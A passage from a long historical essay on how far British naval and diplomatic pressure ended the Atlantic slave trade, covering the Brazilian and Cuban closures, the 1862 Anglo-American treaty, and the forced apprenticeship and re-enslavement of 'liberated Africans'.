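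According to its records, the Anglo-Brazilian court in Sierra Leone decided 109 cases, 81 of them with only British judges present because Brazil was slow to replace officials who died or left. In the other 28, the British and Brazilian judges agreed 18 times. In the 10 cases where they disagreed, the British judge voted to condemn and the Brazilian to acquit, and the arbitrator, chosen by lot, always sided with his own country. The 18 agreements are evidence that a shared law could bind both sides in clear cases. In disputed cases, the freedom of everyone on board depended on which country's arbitrator was drawn.

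## How far British pressure ended the trade

Over sixty years, the treaties, searches and courts freed only about one in twenty of the people whom slavers carried from Africa. The trade ended because Brazil and Cuba, the two large markets remaining in the 1840s, closed and the United States stopped protecting slavers under its flag. Britain's share in ending it therefore depends mostly on why those governments acted.

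### The share intercepted

The counts of captures agree fairly well. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts them at about 1,600 ships and 150,000 people, while The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* gives a range of 150,000 to 200,000 people. The court records support the lower figure. The mixed commissions freed about 86,000 people and British courts acting alone freed another 73,000, for a total of about 159,000.

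The size of the whole trade is less certain. Kaufmann and Pape, using data from the 1980s, estimate an average of 525,000 people a decade in 1811–50, or 2.1 million in total. The SlaveVoyages estimates are higher.

| Period | People embarked | British policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 2.0 million | Britain is the largest carrier |
| 1801–25 | 1.9 million | Abolition in 1807, the first patrols and treaties |
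| 1826–50 | 1.8 million | More treaties; the patrols grow to their peak |
| 1851–66 | 0.2 million | Patrols continue after Brazil closes its market |

Excluding the years before 1808, these estimates total about 3.2 million people, the same as The Maritime Executive's figure for 1808–63. The average for 1811–50 is then nearer 700,000 a decade. If the navy freed 150,000 to 200,000 people, it intercepted 4.7 to 6.3 percent of the captives.

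This share understates what the captures did. A loaded slaver usually carried several hundred people, but the navy freed an average of only 94 per ship, which means that many of the ships were empty when it seized them. Those seizures stopped voyages without freeing anyone. If each of the 1,600 ships would have carried 350 captives, the navy disrupted the shipment of 560,000 people, about 15 percent of the trade that would have taken place had those voyages gone ahead. That probably overstates the captures' direct effect, because an owner who lost a ship could send another, but it leaves out voyages that traders never attempted for fear of capture.

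### What the patrols could do

The navy began with two ships off West Africa in 1808 and had a regular squadron there from 1819. Other ships hunted slavers in the Caribbean and off South America. The naval historian Andrew Lambert said in a History Reclaimed webinar that the African patrol usually had ten to fifteen small vessels, or slightly more. They had to watch thousands of miles of coast.

Britain's anti-slavery patrols peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, when they used more than 14 percent of the fleet. That was a large share for a navy with worldwide duties, but far below some later claims. Lester traces how supporters of a memorial to the West Africa Squadron came to claim that the squadron had used half of the Royal Navy's budget.

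Patrols of this size worked like a tax on the trade. If one voyage in five ends in capture and the owner loses everything, the four that succeed have to pay for all five, which raises the cost of each captive delivered by a quarter. This example is plausible, since the mixed commissions alone dealt with nearly one known voyage in five in 1830–45. But a captive sold in Brazil for several times the price paid in Africa, so a trader could absorb such losses or pass some of them on to the planters, who would then buy fewer people. The patrols could therefore make the trade smaller than it would have been, but they could not stop it while demand stayed strong.

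Demand for enslaved labour grew for most of this time, as coffee spread in Brazil and sugar in Cuba. British consumers added to it after Parliament began to equalise the sugar duties in 1846. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* estimates, from monthly prices and import volumes for 1840–53, that British consumers gained considerably from the change and that much of the gain came from more trade with slave economies.

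### Gwee and Tan on the patrols

In *The Long Campaign* (*Explorations in Economic History*, 2025), the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan use new archival data to study how the patrols grew, how well they worked, whether enforcement at sea or changes in demand did more to end the trade, and why Britain persisted. According to a summary of their results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade, and the large fall came when Brazil passed its law against the trade in 1850. Nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slaving voyages then sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

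The dates in the table support the same conclusion. The number of people embarked fell by only about a tenth between the last quarter of the eighteenth century and the second quarter of the nineteenth, then collapsed after 1850. Such a comparison can make patrols look weaker than they were, though, because Britain sent more warships when the trade was growing. A year with many warships and many slave ships therefore does not show that the warships had no effect.

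David Eltis, the historian whose figures underlie much of this debate, also thought the navy had little effect. In *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987), he argued that the trade was still profitable and valuable to the Americas when it ended, and that the navy could not succeed without help from the governments of the importing countries.

Gwee and Tan also analysed the votes in Parliament on whether to withdraw the patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor in members' support for the patrols, and that members' economic interests mattered less. This fits with Britain keeping ships off West Africa even during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, although the patrols brought it no direct economic benefit. Kaufmann and Pape instead argue that governments feared losing the votes of Protestant Dissenters, which politicians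 could do without sharing the Dissenters' beliefs. Neither explanation fully accounts for the vote of March 1850, because Russell's threat to resign gave Liberals a reason to support the squadron whatever they thought of it.

### The 80 percent claim

Kaufmann and Pape credit "direct British efforts" with eliminating about 80 percent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions to stop importing slaves with eliminating the rest. Yet they also write that the trade continued almost unabated for decades because slavers could switch to another country's flag.

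The two statements are compatible because the 80 percent comes from dividing the trade by market and crediting one government with closing each market. It does not measure what the patrols achieved at sea. Kaufmann and Pape count Brazil's decision in 1850 and Cuba's in 1867 as British achievements because both came "under British coercion". Gwee and Tan compare the patrols with the Brazilian law and find that the law had more effect, while Kaufmann and Pape ask who was responsible for the law. Britain could have ended most of the trade even if it failed to catch most slavers, provided it forced the importing governments to act.

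Warships could apply both kinds of pressure. Even a squadron that intercepts only a small share of slavers on the open sea can blockade a port or burn the ships in it, a threat that a government must take seriously. Wills (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, considers the West Africa Squadron instrumental in changing Britain's image from prolific slave trader to principal emancipator. In Brazil, however, the South American squadron's ships mattered most.

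Kaufmann and Pape's accounting gives Britain either all of the credit for a closure or none, a weakness that better figures would not remove. If British threats and a country's own politics were both needed, each could be given full credit, and the shares would add up to more than 100 percent. The three decisions that closed the remaining trade have to be examined one by one.

### Brazil in 1850

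Brazil had banned the trade once before, in a law of November 1831 that declared free every African brought into the country from then on. *African Slavery and the Reckoning of Brazil* (Lambais and Palma, 2025) finds that arrivals at Salvador and Rio de Janeiro dropped sharply at once, as they did after each of the other prohibitions in the study. But coffee planters wanted workers, local officials took bribes or looked away, and by the late 1830s slavers were landing tens of thousands of people a year. Brazilians still call something done for show "for the English to see", a phrase that tradition traces to this law.

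The second ban worked. These are rounded British estimates of the number of Africans landed in Brazil.

| Year | People landed |
|---|---|
| 1848 | 60,000 |
| 1849 | 54,000 |
| 1850 | 23,000 |
| 1851 | 3,000 |
| 1852 | Under 1,000 |

For several years the British navy used the Act of 1845 against Brazilian slavers mainly on the open sea. In April 1850 the Foreign Office told the Admiralty that the Act did not bar the navy from Brazil's territorial waters. Rear Admiral Barrington Reynolds, who commanded the South American squadron, sent his ships into the harbours that June. At Paranaguá, in the south, HMS *Cormorant* seized slave ships at anchor and exchanged fire with the fort. The emperor's Council of State met on 11 July to decide how to respond. Four days later the foreign minister, Paulino José Soares de Sousa, told the deputies that Brazil could not hold out alone against a power that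 had been trying to end the trade for forty years. Brazil's new law against the trade passed on 4 September.

Leslie Bethell's *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade* (1970) treats this use of force as central, and Lambais and Palma follow Bethell in attributing both the 1831 and 1850 bans to British pressure and naval threats. Palmerston took the same view, and late in life he said that forcing Brazil to give up the trade was the achievement that gave him the purest pleasure.

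Brazilian ministers gave a different account. Eusébio de Queirós, the justice minister after whom the law is named, said in 1852 that the government had already decided to act and that the British attacks only made it harder to do so with dignity. A bill against the trade had been before the deputies since 1848. Eusébio argued that opinion had turned against the trade because planters had bought so many Africans on credit that they were losing their land to the slave traders, and because the growing number of Africans endangered public order. The historian Jeffrey Needell accepts that British force was critical but emphasizes the role of the Conservative ministers, who had the authority to make planters obey.

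Other historians give more weight to slave resistance. Enslaved and freed African Muslims had rebelled in Salvador in 1835, and the authorities discovered further plots in the 1840s. Dale Graden argues that such resistance persuaded the elite that importing more slaves was dangerous. Yellow fever increased the alarm. It reached Rio at the end of 1849 and killed more than four thousand people there within months, and many Brazilians believed slave ships had brought it.

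These fears were real, but they do not explain the timing well. Brazil imported several hundred thousand Africans in the fifteen years between the revolt in Salvador and the law. The Conservatives took office in September 1848, and the trade was near its height for their first year and a half. The bill lay unfinished until British ships entered the harbours, then passed within about ten weeks. Yellow fever fits the timing best of the domestic causes, because it arrived just before the decision. But in July 1850 the Council of State was mainly discussing how to respond to Britain. Brazil was also close to war with Juan Manuel de Rosas, the ruler of Buenos Aires, and could not risk a British blockade at the same time.

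Domestic causes explain much better than British pressure why the 1850 law succeeded where the 1831 law had failed. By 1850 the government had put down the provincial revolts of the previous two decades and had officials on the coast who answered to Rio. It expelled several of the leading traders, many of whom were Portuguese and unpopular. It also made the law acceptable to planters. Importers and crews went before a special naval court, but the planters who bought the captives went before ordinary juries, and the government did not look for the people landed illegally since 1831.

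Richards (2023), in *Anti-Slave-Trade Sovereignty*, finds that the Auditoria Geral da Marinha, the naval court in Rio, made the threat of punishment more credible and helped to end the trade by 1856. Richards argues that abolition strengthened Brazil's sovereignty because Brazil now exercised the authority over slavers that Britain had exercised in its place. Alves Gonçalves (2025), in *Adriane Sanctis de Brito, seeking capture, resisting seizure*, a review of Brito's legal history of the Anglo-Brazilian treaty, points to a similar pattern in earlier decades, when former colonies used international law to assert their independence. A Brazilian minister who resented the British attacks thus had a patriotic reason to suppress the trade himself.

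Britain suspended its attacks in July 1850 to let the Brazilian government act, but renewed the threat in January 1851, after the law had passed, when its envoy thought enforcement too slow. Some slavers continued to land captives illegally. The trade was considered extinct from around 1856, but *Between the Wizard and the Fire-Eaters* (Silva, 2024) examines records of illegal slave trading to Brazil from as late as 1866–70.

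British pressure was therefore probably necessary for Brazil to end the trade in 1850, but it was not sufficient. Brazil had also passed the law of 1831 under British pressure, though without warships in its harbours, and that law failed because no government was both willing and able to enforce it. Lambais and Palma make a stronger assumption, that the bans were unrelated to Brazilian conditions because Britain was pushing for them. They need this assumption to use the bans to measure the slave trade's effect on free workers' wages, which rose by about 40 percent after the ban of 1850. The assumption is plausible for the timing of that ban, but less so for its success.

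### The American treaty of 1862

After 1850 Cuba was the only large market left, and the American flag was the slavers' best protection on the way there. New York became a centre for fitting out their ships. Britain tried force again in the spring of 1858, when its cruisers stopped and boarded a series of American merchant ships near Cuba. Congress was outraged, the United States sent warships to the area, and the British government gave up its claim to a right of visit in peacetime.

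Four years later the United States granted Britain by treaty the right of search that Britain had failed to take. The secretary of state, William Seward, and the British envoy in Washington, Lord Lyons, signed the agreement on 7 April 1862. Each navy could search the other country's merchant ships within 200 miles of the African coast or 30 leagues of Cuba. The treaty included an equipment clause and provided for mixed courts at Sierra Leone, Cape Town and New York.

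The Civil War had changed the American position. The senators of the seceding states, who would have led the opposition, had left Washington, and the Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. The government had recalled most of its African squadron to blockade the South, so only the British could police American slavers off Africa. Abraham Lincoln also had a strong interest in keeping Britain from recognising the Confederacy. The two countries had come close to war the previous winter, after an American captain removed two Confederate envoys from the British mail steamer *Trent*. A treaty against the slave trade would make it harder for the British public to sympathise with the South.

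British pressure was still a political liability for an American government, so Seward arranged the correspondence to make the British-drafted proposal seem to come from Washington. He added a ten-year limit, which Britain had not asked for, so that Lyons could object and then concede the point.

Britain had sought a treaty allowing searches of American ships for over forty years, so British pressure alone was clearly not sufficient. Nor was it the main reason for the change. The Republican government was already acting against slavers in the ports and courts, as Nathaniel Gordon's execution in February 1862 showed. The decision was largely American, but Britain provided most of the means of enforcing it because the American navy was busy elsewhere.

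The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the war and the prosecutions. The three mixed courts never heard a case, which could mean that the treaty deterred slavers from using the American flag or that they were already abandoning it. British officials estimated that slavers landed about 24,000 people in Cuba in 1861 and about 11,000 in 1862. The fall began too soon for the treaty alone to have caused it, since a voyage from New York to Africa and on to Cuba took months. But without the treaty, slavers could have gone back to the American flag as soon as the fear caused by Gordon's hanging had passed.

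### Cuba in 1867

Spain took British money for its promise to end the trade, but for most of the next fifty years its officials in Cuba let slavers land, often for a bribe on each captive. Under British pressure, Spain passed a penal law in 1845 that punished traders but forbade the authorities to enter plantations to investigate where the slaves had come from. Once a planter had moved new captives inland, they were practically out of reach of the law.

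Britain could have attacked Cuban ports as it attacked Brazilian ones. Kaufmann and Pape record a war scare with Spain in 1853 and British disputes with the United States over Cuba in the same decade. The disputes with the United States help explain why Britain held back. Southern US politicians wanted Cuba as a new slave state, and many Cuban planters saw annexation as the safest way to keep their slaves. If Britain had pushed Spain too hard, the planters might have turned to the Americans, and Britain would have faced a slave-owning power it could not coerce. Spain knew this and used that risk to resist British pressure.

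The Civil War removed that protection. After the Union's victory in 1865, annexation by the United States would have ended slavery in Cuba. Spain could no longer play Britain and the United States off against each other, because the reunited United States had no slave states and no reason to shield the trade. It also had a large army, and Spain had to consider that it might use the trade as a pretext for taking the island.

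Opinion was changing in Spain and Cuba too. Domingo Dulce, the captain-general who governed Cuba from 1862 to 1866, pursued slave traders more seriously than most of his predecessors. In Havana, reformers born on the island wanted to end the trade, partly because they feared a growing Black majority and hoped to attract white settlers. Planters could also use Chinese contract workers, who had been arriving since 1847 and were often treated much like slaves. Julio Vizcarrondo, a Puerto Rican, founded the Spanish Abolitionist Society in Madrid in 1865. The following year the government introduced a tougher law, which took effect in Cuba in 1867. It set up a register of slaves and presumed that any Black person missing from it was free, so plantations offered much less protection for illegal purchases.

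The trade to Cuba had collapsed before the law that is usually said to have ended it. British estimates of arrivals fell to about 7,000 in 1864, and only small numbers followed in the next two years, so the causes must lie mainly in the first half of the 1860s. British diplomats had by then been complaining to Madrid for almost half a century, so their pressure alone cannot explain the sudden change. The new factors were the slavers' loss of the American flag, the defeat of the slave South and a more determined captain-general.

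Kaufmann and Pape's phrase "under British coercion" fits Cuba much less well than Brazil. British pressure was one cause among several, though probably a necessary one for the way the trade ended. When American policy denied slavers the protection of the American flag, the loss would have mattered little to them if they could have sailed safely under another. But over forty years, British treaties had left no other major maritime flag that gave them that safety, and any warship could search a ship that sailed without a flag.

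## What British suppression did to the people it was meant to free

British captures kept about 160,000 people out of the slave markets of Cuba and Brazil, but few of these "liberated Africans", as officials called them, were then free to go home or choose their work. The Act of 1807 let the Crown enlist them in the armed forces or bind them, adults included, as apprentices for up to fourteen years, and made either arrangement as legally binding as if they had agreed to it. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts 180,969 people whom Britain and other governments took from slave traders, and estimates that Britain had some control over what happened to 156,000 of them.

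### The voyage to court and the register

Most captives had to make another sea voyage under guard before they were freed. From Bonny, in the Niger Delta, a captured ship could take almost as long to reach the court at Freetown as a slaver took to reach the eastern Caribbean, and the death rates were similar. The naval officer James Bowly wrote home in 1863 that only about 200 of the 540 captives on one ship had survived the passage. Wills, who quotes Bowly in The Conversation, also quotes Samuel Ajayi Crowther, later the first African bishop of the Anglican Church. Crowther was on a Portuguese slaver that the navy captured in 1822, and he remembered being "in the hands of new conquerors". On another captured ship, the *Progreso*, the naval crew forced the captives, most of them children, back into the hold and flogged them for stealing water, according to *The Bonds of Freedom*, Publishers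 Weekly's review of a book by Richards.

More than half of all liberated Africans landed at Freetown in Sierra Leone, a colony that British abolitionists had founded for free Black settlers. Clerks there kept registers of each person's name, appearance and estimated age, with a last column, headed "Disposal", for what became of them. *Abolition's Adolescence* (Anderson, 2022) calculates from these registers that 39 percent were fourteen or younger. A visitor in 1834 watched officials decide "in a glance" whether someone was over fourteen, which largely determined what happened to that person next. In the early years the captors had a financial interest in the decision, because under the Act of 1807 they received £40 for a man, £30 for a woman and only £10 for a child.

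### Apprentices, soldiers and plantation workers

The first 167 people to land under the Act came off two American ships in March 1808. The governor put forty of the strongest men to work for the government for three years and apprenticed the rest, 95 of them children. According to a witness, settlers collected the apprentices from a cattle pen behind the fort, where the jailer demanded twenty dollars for each. When 21 apprentices ran away, officials put them in irons and jailed them.

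Thomas Perronet Thompson, a young friend of Wilberforce, became governor that July. He told London that people had bought these Africans and declared the apprenticeships void. But Zachary Macaulay, a leading abolitionist and former governor, wanted apprenticeships of up to seven years as a way of "promoting civilization", and the colony's supporters in England had Thompson recalled. Yet Anderson finds that apprenticeship continued under Thompson, who took two girls, aged four and seven, as his own apprentices.

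Adults soon escaped apprenticeship almost entirely. Their terms averaged about three years at first, but from 1816 most went straight to villages outside Freetown, where they could farm, trade or look for paid work. Children served much longer terms, averaging thirteen years for five-year-olds in the early registers. Officials cut back apprenticeship while missionaries were looking after the children, then expanded it again after 1824 to save money.

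Colonists in Sierra Leone received far fewer liberated Africans as farm labourers or servants than the 75,000 or more that Lester reports, a number that may come from counting everyone who settled in the colony. According to a census, only 4,365 of the 43,058 people received there by October 1833 had become apprentices or servants on arrival. The full number was higher, because village managers apprenticed many children later, and 4,700 people were under indenture at the end of 1832 alone. But there is no sign in either figure that most liberated Africans in the colony worked for a master.

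Apprentices farmed, fished, carried goods and did housework without pay, and hardly anyone checked on them. In 1831 an apprentice called William complained that his master had starved him for nearly two days, flogged him for taking food and rubbed salt into the wounds. A court ended the indenture. Another apprentice complained of neglect and spent a month in a house of correction after officials could not confirm the complaint. Some masters sold their apprentices to slave traders outside the colony. Others taught their apprentices a trade or took them into the family. A successful Yoruba trader picked out James Will as a boy in 1830. Within four years Will was running his master's shop, and he later owned one himself.

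Before 1816 the army took most of the liberated African men under thirty. Estimates of how many it enlisted in total range from about 8,000 to 12,000. The recruits had no more choice than sailors the navy forced into service, but they received pay and eventually pensions, and some veterans founded villages near Freetown.

After emancipation, West Indian planters ran short of workers and asked to recruit in Africa. The government first tried voluntary emigration, with one-year contracts and a free passage home after five years. Bad reports came back and few people volunteered. Officials then began sending new arrivals straight to the Caribbean, often deciding this while the people were still aboard the slave ship, and cut off food to those who refused. Between 1842 and 1863 more than 30,000 people went in this way. Sierra Leone ended apprenticeship in 1848, which Anderson attributes mainly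 to the same demand for labour. The acting governor hoped that people who could no longer live off unpaid apprentices would be more willing to emigrate.

The main outcomes, most of them from Domingues da Silva and colleagues, overlap because many people moved more than once.

| Outcome | People | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in Sierra Leone | About 60,000 | Most adults free to work for themselves after the first years; many children apprenticed |
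| Taken to the British Caribbean | About 55,000 | Indentures of one to fourteen years |
| Stayed in Brazil | About 11,000 | Fourteen years of forced work, often much longer |
| Freed by the court at Havana | 10,799 | About 6,000 left for British colonies or gained their freedom; the rest worked like slaves until at least 1870 |

### Captured and sold a second time

Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp had come off slave ships and lived in Sierra Leone as liberated Africans. Peters and Mering later left the colony to work in the canoe trade to the south, and Sharp left to work on a farm inland. Local rulers or kidnappers seized all three. Peters's captors traded him for ivory, Mering's accused him of damaging property, and Sharp's held him as compensation because an acquaintance had taken another man's wife.

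By November 1844 a Spanish slave trader named Louis had bought all three men. They told him they were "Her Majesty's subjects", though Britain did not give liberated Africans in Sierra Leone that status until 1853. Louis flogged and chained them and put them on the *Engañador* with 345 other captives. A British warship captured the ship, and the court at Freetown freed the three men for the second time.

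On 20 December they swore statements before a magistrate, and Lieutenant-Governor William Fergusson asked the navy to act. In February 1845 Commodore William Jones landed at Gallinas with 286 men, burned a slave trader's storehouse and destroyed three towns. Three local people died. The chiefs replied that the navy had forced them at gunpoint to sign the treaties they were supposed to have broken. Mering had accused one of them, Prince Manna, of selling him, and Manna asked for a trial at which Mering would have to repeat the charge in person. By June another chief, Harry Tucker, had compensated Elizabeth Eastman, a woman from Sierra Leone whom Louis had flogged for trying to help Peters. The compensation included the release of five slaves.

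The three men's testimony prompted a squadron to act within weeks, so freed people had some influence over British power, but none over how Britain used it. Jones punished whole towns, whether or not the inhabitants had taken part in the sales, and did not ask the Admiralty for approval until two weeks after the first attack.

### Lagos and the road to annexation

Keene found that British treaties with African rulers had less equal terms than those with European states. The treaties with African rulers also gave naval officers a reason to return, and some committed Britain to protecting slavery. In 1837 the governor of Sierra Leone agreed to pay yearly sums to fifteen neighbouring chiefs, who promised to send back any liberated Africans who had been kidnapped. In return, he promised to send back any of the chiefs' slaves who fled to Freetown.

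Britain went much further at Lagos, a leading slave port in what is now Nigeria. Kosoko drove his uncle Akitoye from the throne in 1845. Akitoye asked for British help and promised to end the slave trade. Missionaries supported him, and Crowther, by then a clergyman, put the case for intervention to Palmerston in London in 1851. The navy's first attack, in November, failed. A second, at the end of December, drove Kosoko out, and Akitoye signed a treaty that banned the export of slaves, opened the port to British trade and protected missionaries.

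In August 1861 Britain annexed Lagos. Akitoye's son Dosunmu, now king, signed it away in return for a pension, with a British warship in the harbour. He and his chiefs protested to Queen Victoria that British officers had threatened to destroy the town if he refused. The British government said it needed the port to end the slave trade, to protect lawful commerce and to hold back the neighbouring kingdom of Dahomey.

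Ending the slave trade was a real reason for Britain's attack on Lagos in 1851, but not a sufficient one. Brazil had almost closed its market by then, so slave exports from Lagos would have fallen sharply anyway. Lagos was also an outlet for palm oil, which British merchants were buying in growing amounts. Palmerston saw no conflict between the two aims, because he expected lawful trade to replace the trade in slaves. But since the policy served both, British officials had little reason to ask whether morality or profit justified taking the town.

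The same reasoning later spread across the continent. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021), a chapter in a history of humanitarian intervention, argues that the campaign against the slave trade produced the new idea that states could intervene militarily to enforce a humanitarian rule. According to Doulton's *The Royal Navy's anti-slavery campaign in the western Indian Ocean, c. 1860-1890* (2010), the navy's patrols off East Africa were absorbed into the protection of British interests in the late 1880s, during the "scramble" for African territory.

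In 1890 a conference of seventeen states in Brussels declared colonial administration one of the best means of stopping the slave trade in the African interior. It also let King Leopold of Belgium tax imports into his Congo colony to pay for suppressing the trade. At the time, his officials were forcing Congolese people to collect rubber, and enormous numbers of people died as a result. In Northern Nigeria, which Britain conquered around 1900 partly in the name of ending slave raids, slavery did not become completely illegal until 1936.

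### Was empire the purpose?

Historians disagree about how closely the humanitarian campaign was tied to the empire. Maeve Ryan argues that British rule over liberated Africans was the first modern humanitarian government, and that its language of compassion legitimated imperial and commercial interests. In her view, it rested on the idea that the powerful may improve the lives of the worst-off without their consent. In *Free to Build an Empire*, a review of Ryan's book, Jones Corredera (2024) writes that liberated slaves were free to "build, defend and expand the empire". Richards, in *The bonds of freedom*, likewise describes patrols that seized captives, "liberated" them and forced them into bonded labour. Lester considers the usual story of rescue a myth that hides all this.

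Defenders of the campaign, such as the theologian Nigel Biggar, reply that Britain spent a great deal of money and lost many lives on it, and that religious duty counted for more than financial gain. The labour figures give them some support. Fewer than a third of the people under British control ever worked in the export industries of the British Caribbean. Domingues da Silva and colleagues conclude that if the policy was meant to supply the sugar colonies with workers, it was not very successful, partly because many Africans resisted.

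British policy in West Africa before the 1880s also does not look like a plan for conquest. In 1865 a parliamentary committee advised against taking any more territory there and hoped to withdraw from most of what Britain held. Governors of Sierra Leone usually had to negotiate for people whom neighbouring rulers had re-enslaved. Between 1845 and 1862, at least forty such negotiations brought back at least 120 people. In 1860 John McFoy escaped to Freetown after thirty years of re-enslavement and asked for his family. The king of Malaghea sent McFoy's five children, and the governor, treating the king as a fellow ruler, sent him a gift of £10.

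This is good evidence against the idea that Britain adopted abolition in order to build an empire, but much weaker evidence against Ryan's argument, which concerns what the policy allowed. Antislavery could make the annexation of Lagos easier to defend even if nobody in 1807 had foreseen it. The people who extended British power were often officers and consuls acting on their own judgment, and London found it hard to disown them because their cause was popular at home.

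### Being right about one wrong

The abolitionists were right that nobody may ship people across an ocean for sale, but many of them had a much worse view of what was owed to a person rescued from a slave ship. They still held the belief, common in their class, that poor people would not work enough unless someone made them. English parishes had long apprenticed orphans and pauper children without their consent, and the Act of 1807 applied much the same treatment to African adults. Racial prejudice made this easier, but the basic idea came from English poor relief.

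A state can therefore correct one grave wrong without having better moral judgment than its rivals on other matters. In 1839, the year of the Act against Portuguese slavers, Palmerston and his colleagues decided to send a fleet against China after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants were smuggling into the country.

Success against the slave trade may even have made British judgment worse. Doulton describes how Britons came to treat the campaign as proof of their moral progress and national superiority. People who believe this about themselves have less reason to listen to complaints from those they have rescued. According to the University of Cambridge's *Humanitarian governance and British antislavery world system*, British officials expected liberated Africans to "repay the debt of their salvation".

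### Who objected, and who listened

Britain's many critics found most of the faults at the time, and individual complaints sometimes succeeded. In 1812 six Africans on a captured ship petitioned the court at Freetown to keep them off the register because they had never been slaves and did not need liberating. The court agreed. A royal commission sent in 1821 to Tortola, in the British Virgin Islands, found that many apprentices had fled by boat to the Danish island of St Thomas. In 1828 the government cancelled the existing apprenticeships and for some years allowed only one-year terms for new arrivals.

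Criticism of the system as a whole usually failed. Thompson lost his post. Robert Thorpe, the colony's first chief justice, repeated his charges in print in 1815, and the Quaker teacher Hannah Kilham warned in 1830 that people were selling apprentices back into slavery. Apprenticeship nevertheless lasted until 1848. Lieutenant-Governor Alexander Findlay reported twenty to thirty complaints from apprentices on an ordinary day and asked for an official to protect them, but the British government declined his request.

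In 1840 King Siaka of Gendema and his allies wrote to the governor that the law of nations applied to them "although we are Africans", and that the navy could not lawfully blockade a foreign port in peacetime. Spanish slave traders may have drafted the letter, but its argument was much the same as Scott's in *Le Louis*. Captain Denman raided Gallinas that year anyway. When a Spanish trader sued him, an English court ruled in 1848 that the government's later approval had made the raid an act of state, so Denman was not liable.

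Bamba Mina Lahai, the king of Malaghea, did better in 1855 because his people won. A British force of 150 men came to demand compensation for damage to traders' property and burned most of his town. Thirty of the men drowned, and another 32 died, went missing or were captured. The governor gave up the claim in return for the prisoners, and the British government dismissed him.

Freed people in Brazil had no such power. In August 1850 a group of liberated Africans in the Rio house of correction wrote to the British consul, Robert Hesketh, that they had served nineteen years instead of fourteen. In November they wrote again, calling themselves "slaves until death". Hesketh filed the letter with a survey he was making of liberated Africans, and nothing came of it. In those same months Britain was using warships to make Brazil end the slave trade, but it did not use them for people whom its own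 treaty had promised to free. It had also lost its best means of watching over them when the joint court at Rio closed in 1845, because the court's British judge had reported abuses until then.

Britain could sometimes correct other countries. From 1848 France bought slaves in Africa and shipped them to its colonies as contract workers, which differed little in practice from what Britain was doing with new arrivals at Freetown. Britain pressed France to stop, and in 1861 agreed to let it recruit workers in India instead. No foreign government had enough power over Britain to make it end its own practice at Freetown. More independent powers would not by themselves have protected liberated Africans, though, since Cuba and Brazil treated them worse than Britain did.

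The ability of liberated Africans to leave limited British policy more than anything else. Around Freetown they had land to settle and no plantation economy to hold them, and perhaps 11,000 people from nearby regions went home. Officials had to abandon their plans for long adult apprenticeships. On the remote island of St Helena, which had little farmland, people had nowhere to go, and officials shipped about 95 percent of the survivors across the Atlantic.

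## Whether abolition would have come without Britain

Britain treated many of the people it freed badly, but it may still have been the only power that could have ended the Atlantic slave trade when it did. Historians call this a question of contingency, or how far an outcome depended on particular events without which it would have come much later or never. Even a delay would have been terrible, because slavers carried about 72,000 people a year from Africa in 1826–50, and each further decade at that rate would have added 720,000.

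The answer depends on how likely a movement against the trade was to arise in Britain and on what other states would have done without one. Most of the literature is about the movement, but the literature's boldest conclusion, that slavery could easily still be legal today, also depends on what those other states would have done.

### A movement without precedent

Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian who has done most to argue that the movement was contingent, begins with the long history of disapproval of slavery that did not lead to abolition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, he points out that late Roman and early medieval legal thinkers already considered slavery contrary to nature. The idea of natural rights was also centuries old before anyone used it on behalf of enslaved Africans.

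The objections people did raise were narrow. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas. Islamic revivals in West Africa aimed partly to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but did not reject slavery itself. The Catholic Church mostly tried to make slaveholders behave better. Even being enslaved did not always turn people against the practice. Brown mentions slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria who were captured, shipped to the Americas, and went back to the trade when they got home.

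A movement therefore needed more than the belief that slavery was wrong, and it could have failed at several points. Quakers in Pennsylvania lived among slaves, but their society could manage without slave labour. In Barbados, where sugar planters depended on it, Quakers soon silenced those among them who opposed slavery. When American Quakers asked Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, the rich and well-connected members there at first refused because they did not want to attract attention.

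Brown argues in *Moral Capital*, his 2006 book on the abolition movement's origins, that the American crisis was decisive. Once Britons and Americans were blaming each other for slavery, it began to look like something people had chosen, and opposing it became a way to prove one's virtue. He traces the movement's power to a British yearning for moral worth after the American war ended in defeat in 1783.

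Several groups could use the cause for their own purposes. In Wyman-McCarthy's summary of the book, Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their denominational identity. Others hoped to restore the empire's reputation or to attack it. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think such motives made anyone insincere, since people rarely act on a principle unless it connects with other things they care about.

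American independence also removed an obstacle to abolition. If the mainland colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger, and ministers would have been afraid to provoke it. The colonists had rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so Brown doubts that they would have let London make rules about their slaves.

Brown's argument is usually cited to show how lucky the movement was, but it also supports the view that correcting a moral wrong requires independent centres of power. Brown argues that antislavery became politically useful when one empire split into two rivals, each with a reason to expose the other's part in slavery.

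### How unlikely it was

According to Brown, luck mattered most at the start of the movement. Once a movement existed, he thinks, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely. From 1787 to 1838, British campaigners were always ready to use political openings they had not created, such as the change of ministry in 1806 and the Reform Act of 1832. Their case was also easy to make to the public, because signing a petition required almost no sacrifice in a country with hardly any slaves.

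The historian Michael Taylor sees more luck in the later stages. According to MacAskill, Taylor thinks emancipation could have taken decades longer, and might have stalled altogether if it had not come by 1838, because Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay both died in the 1830s. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

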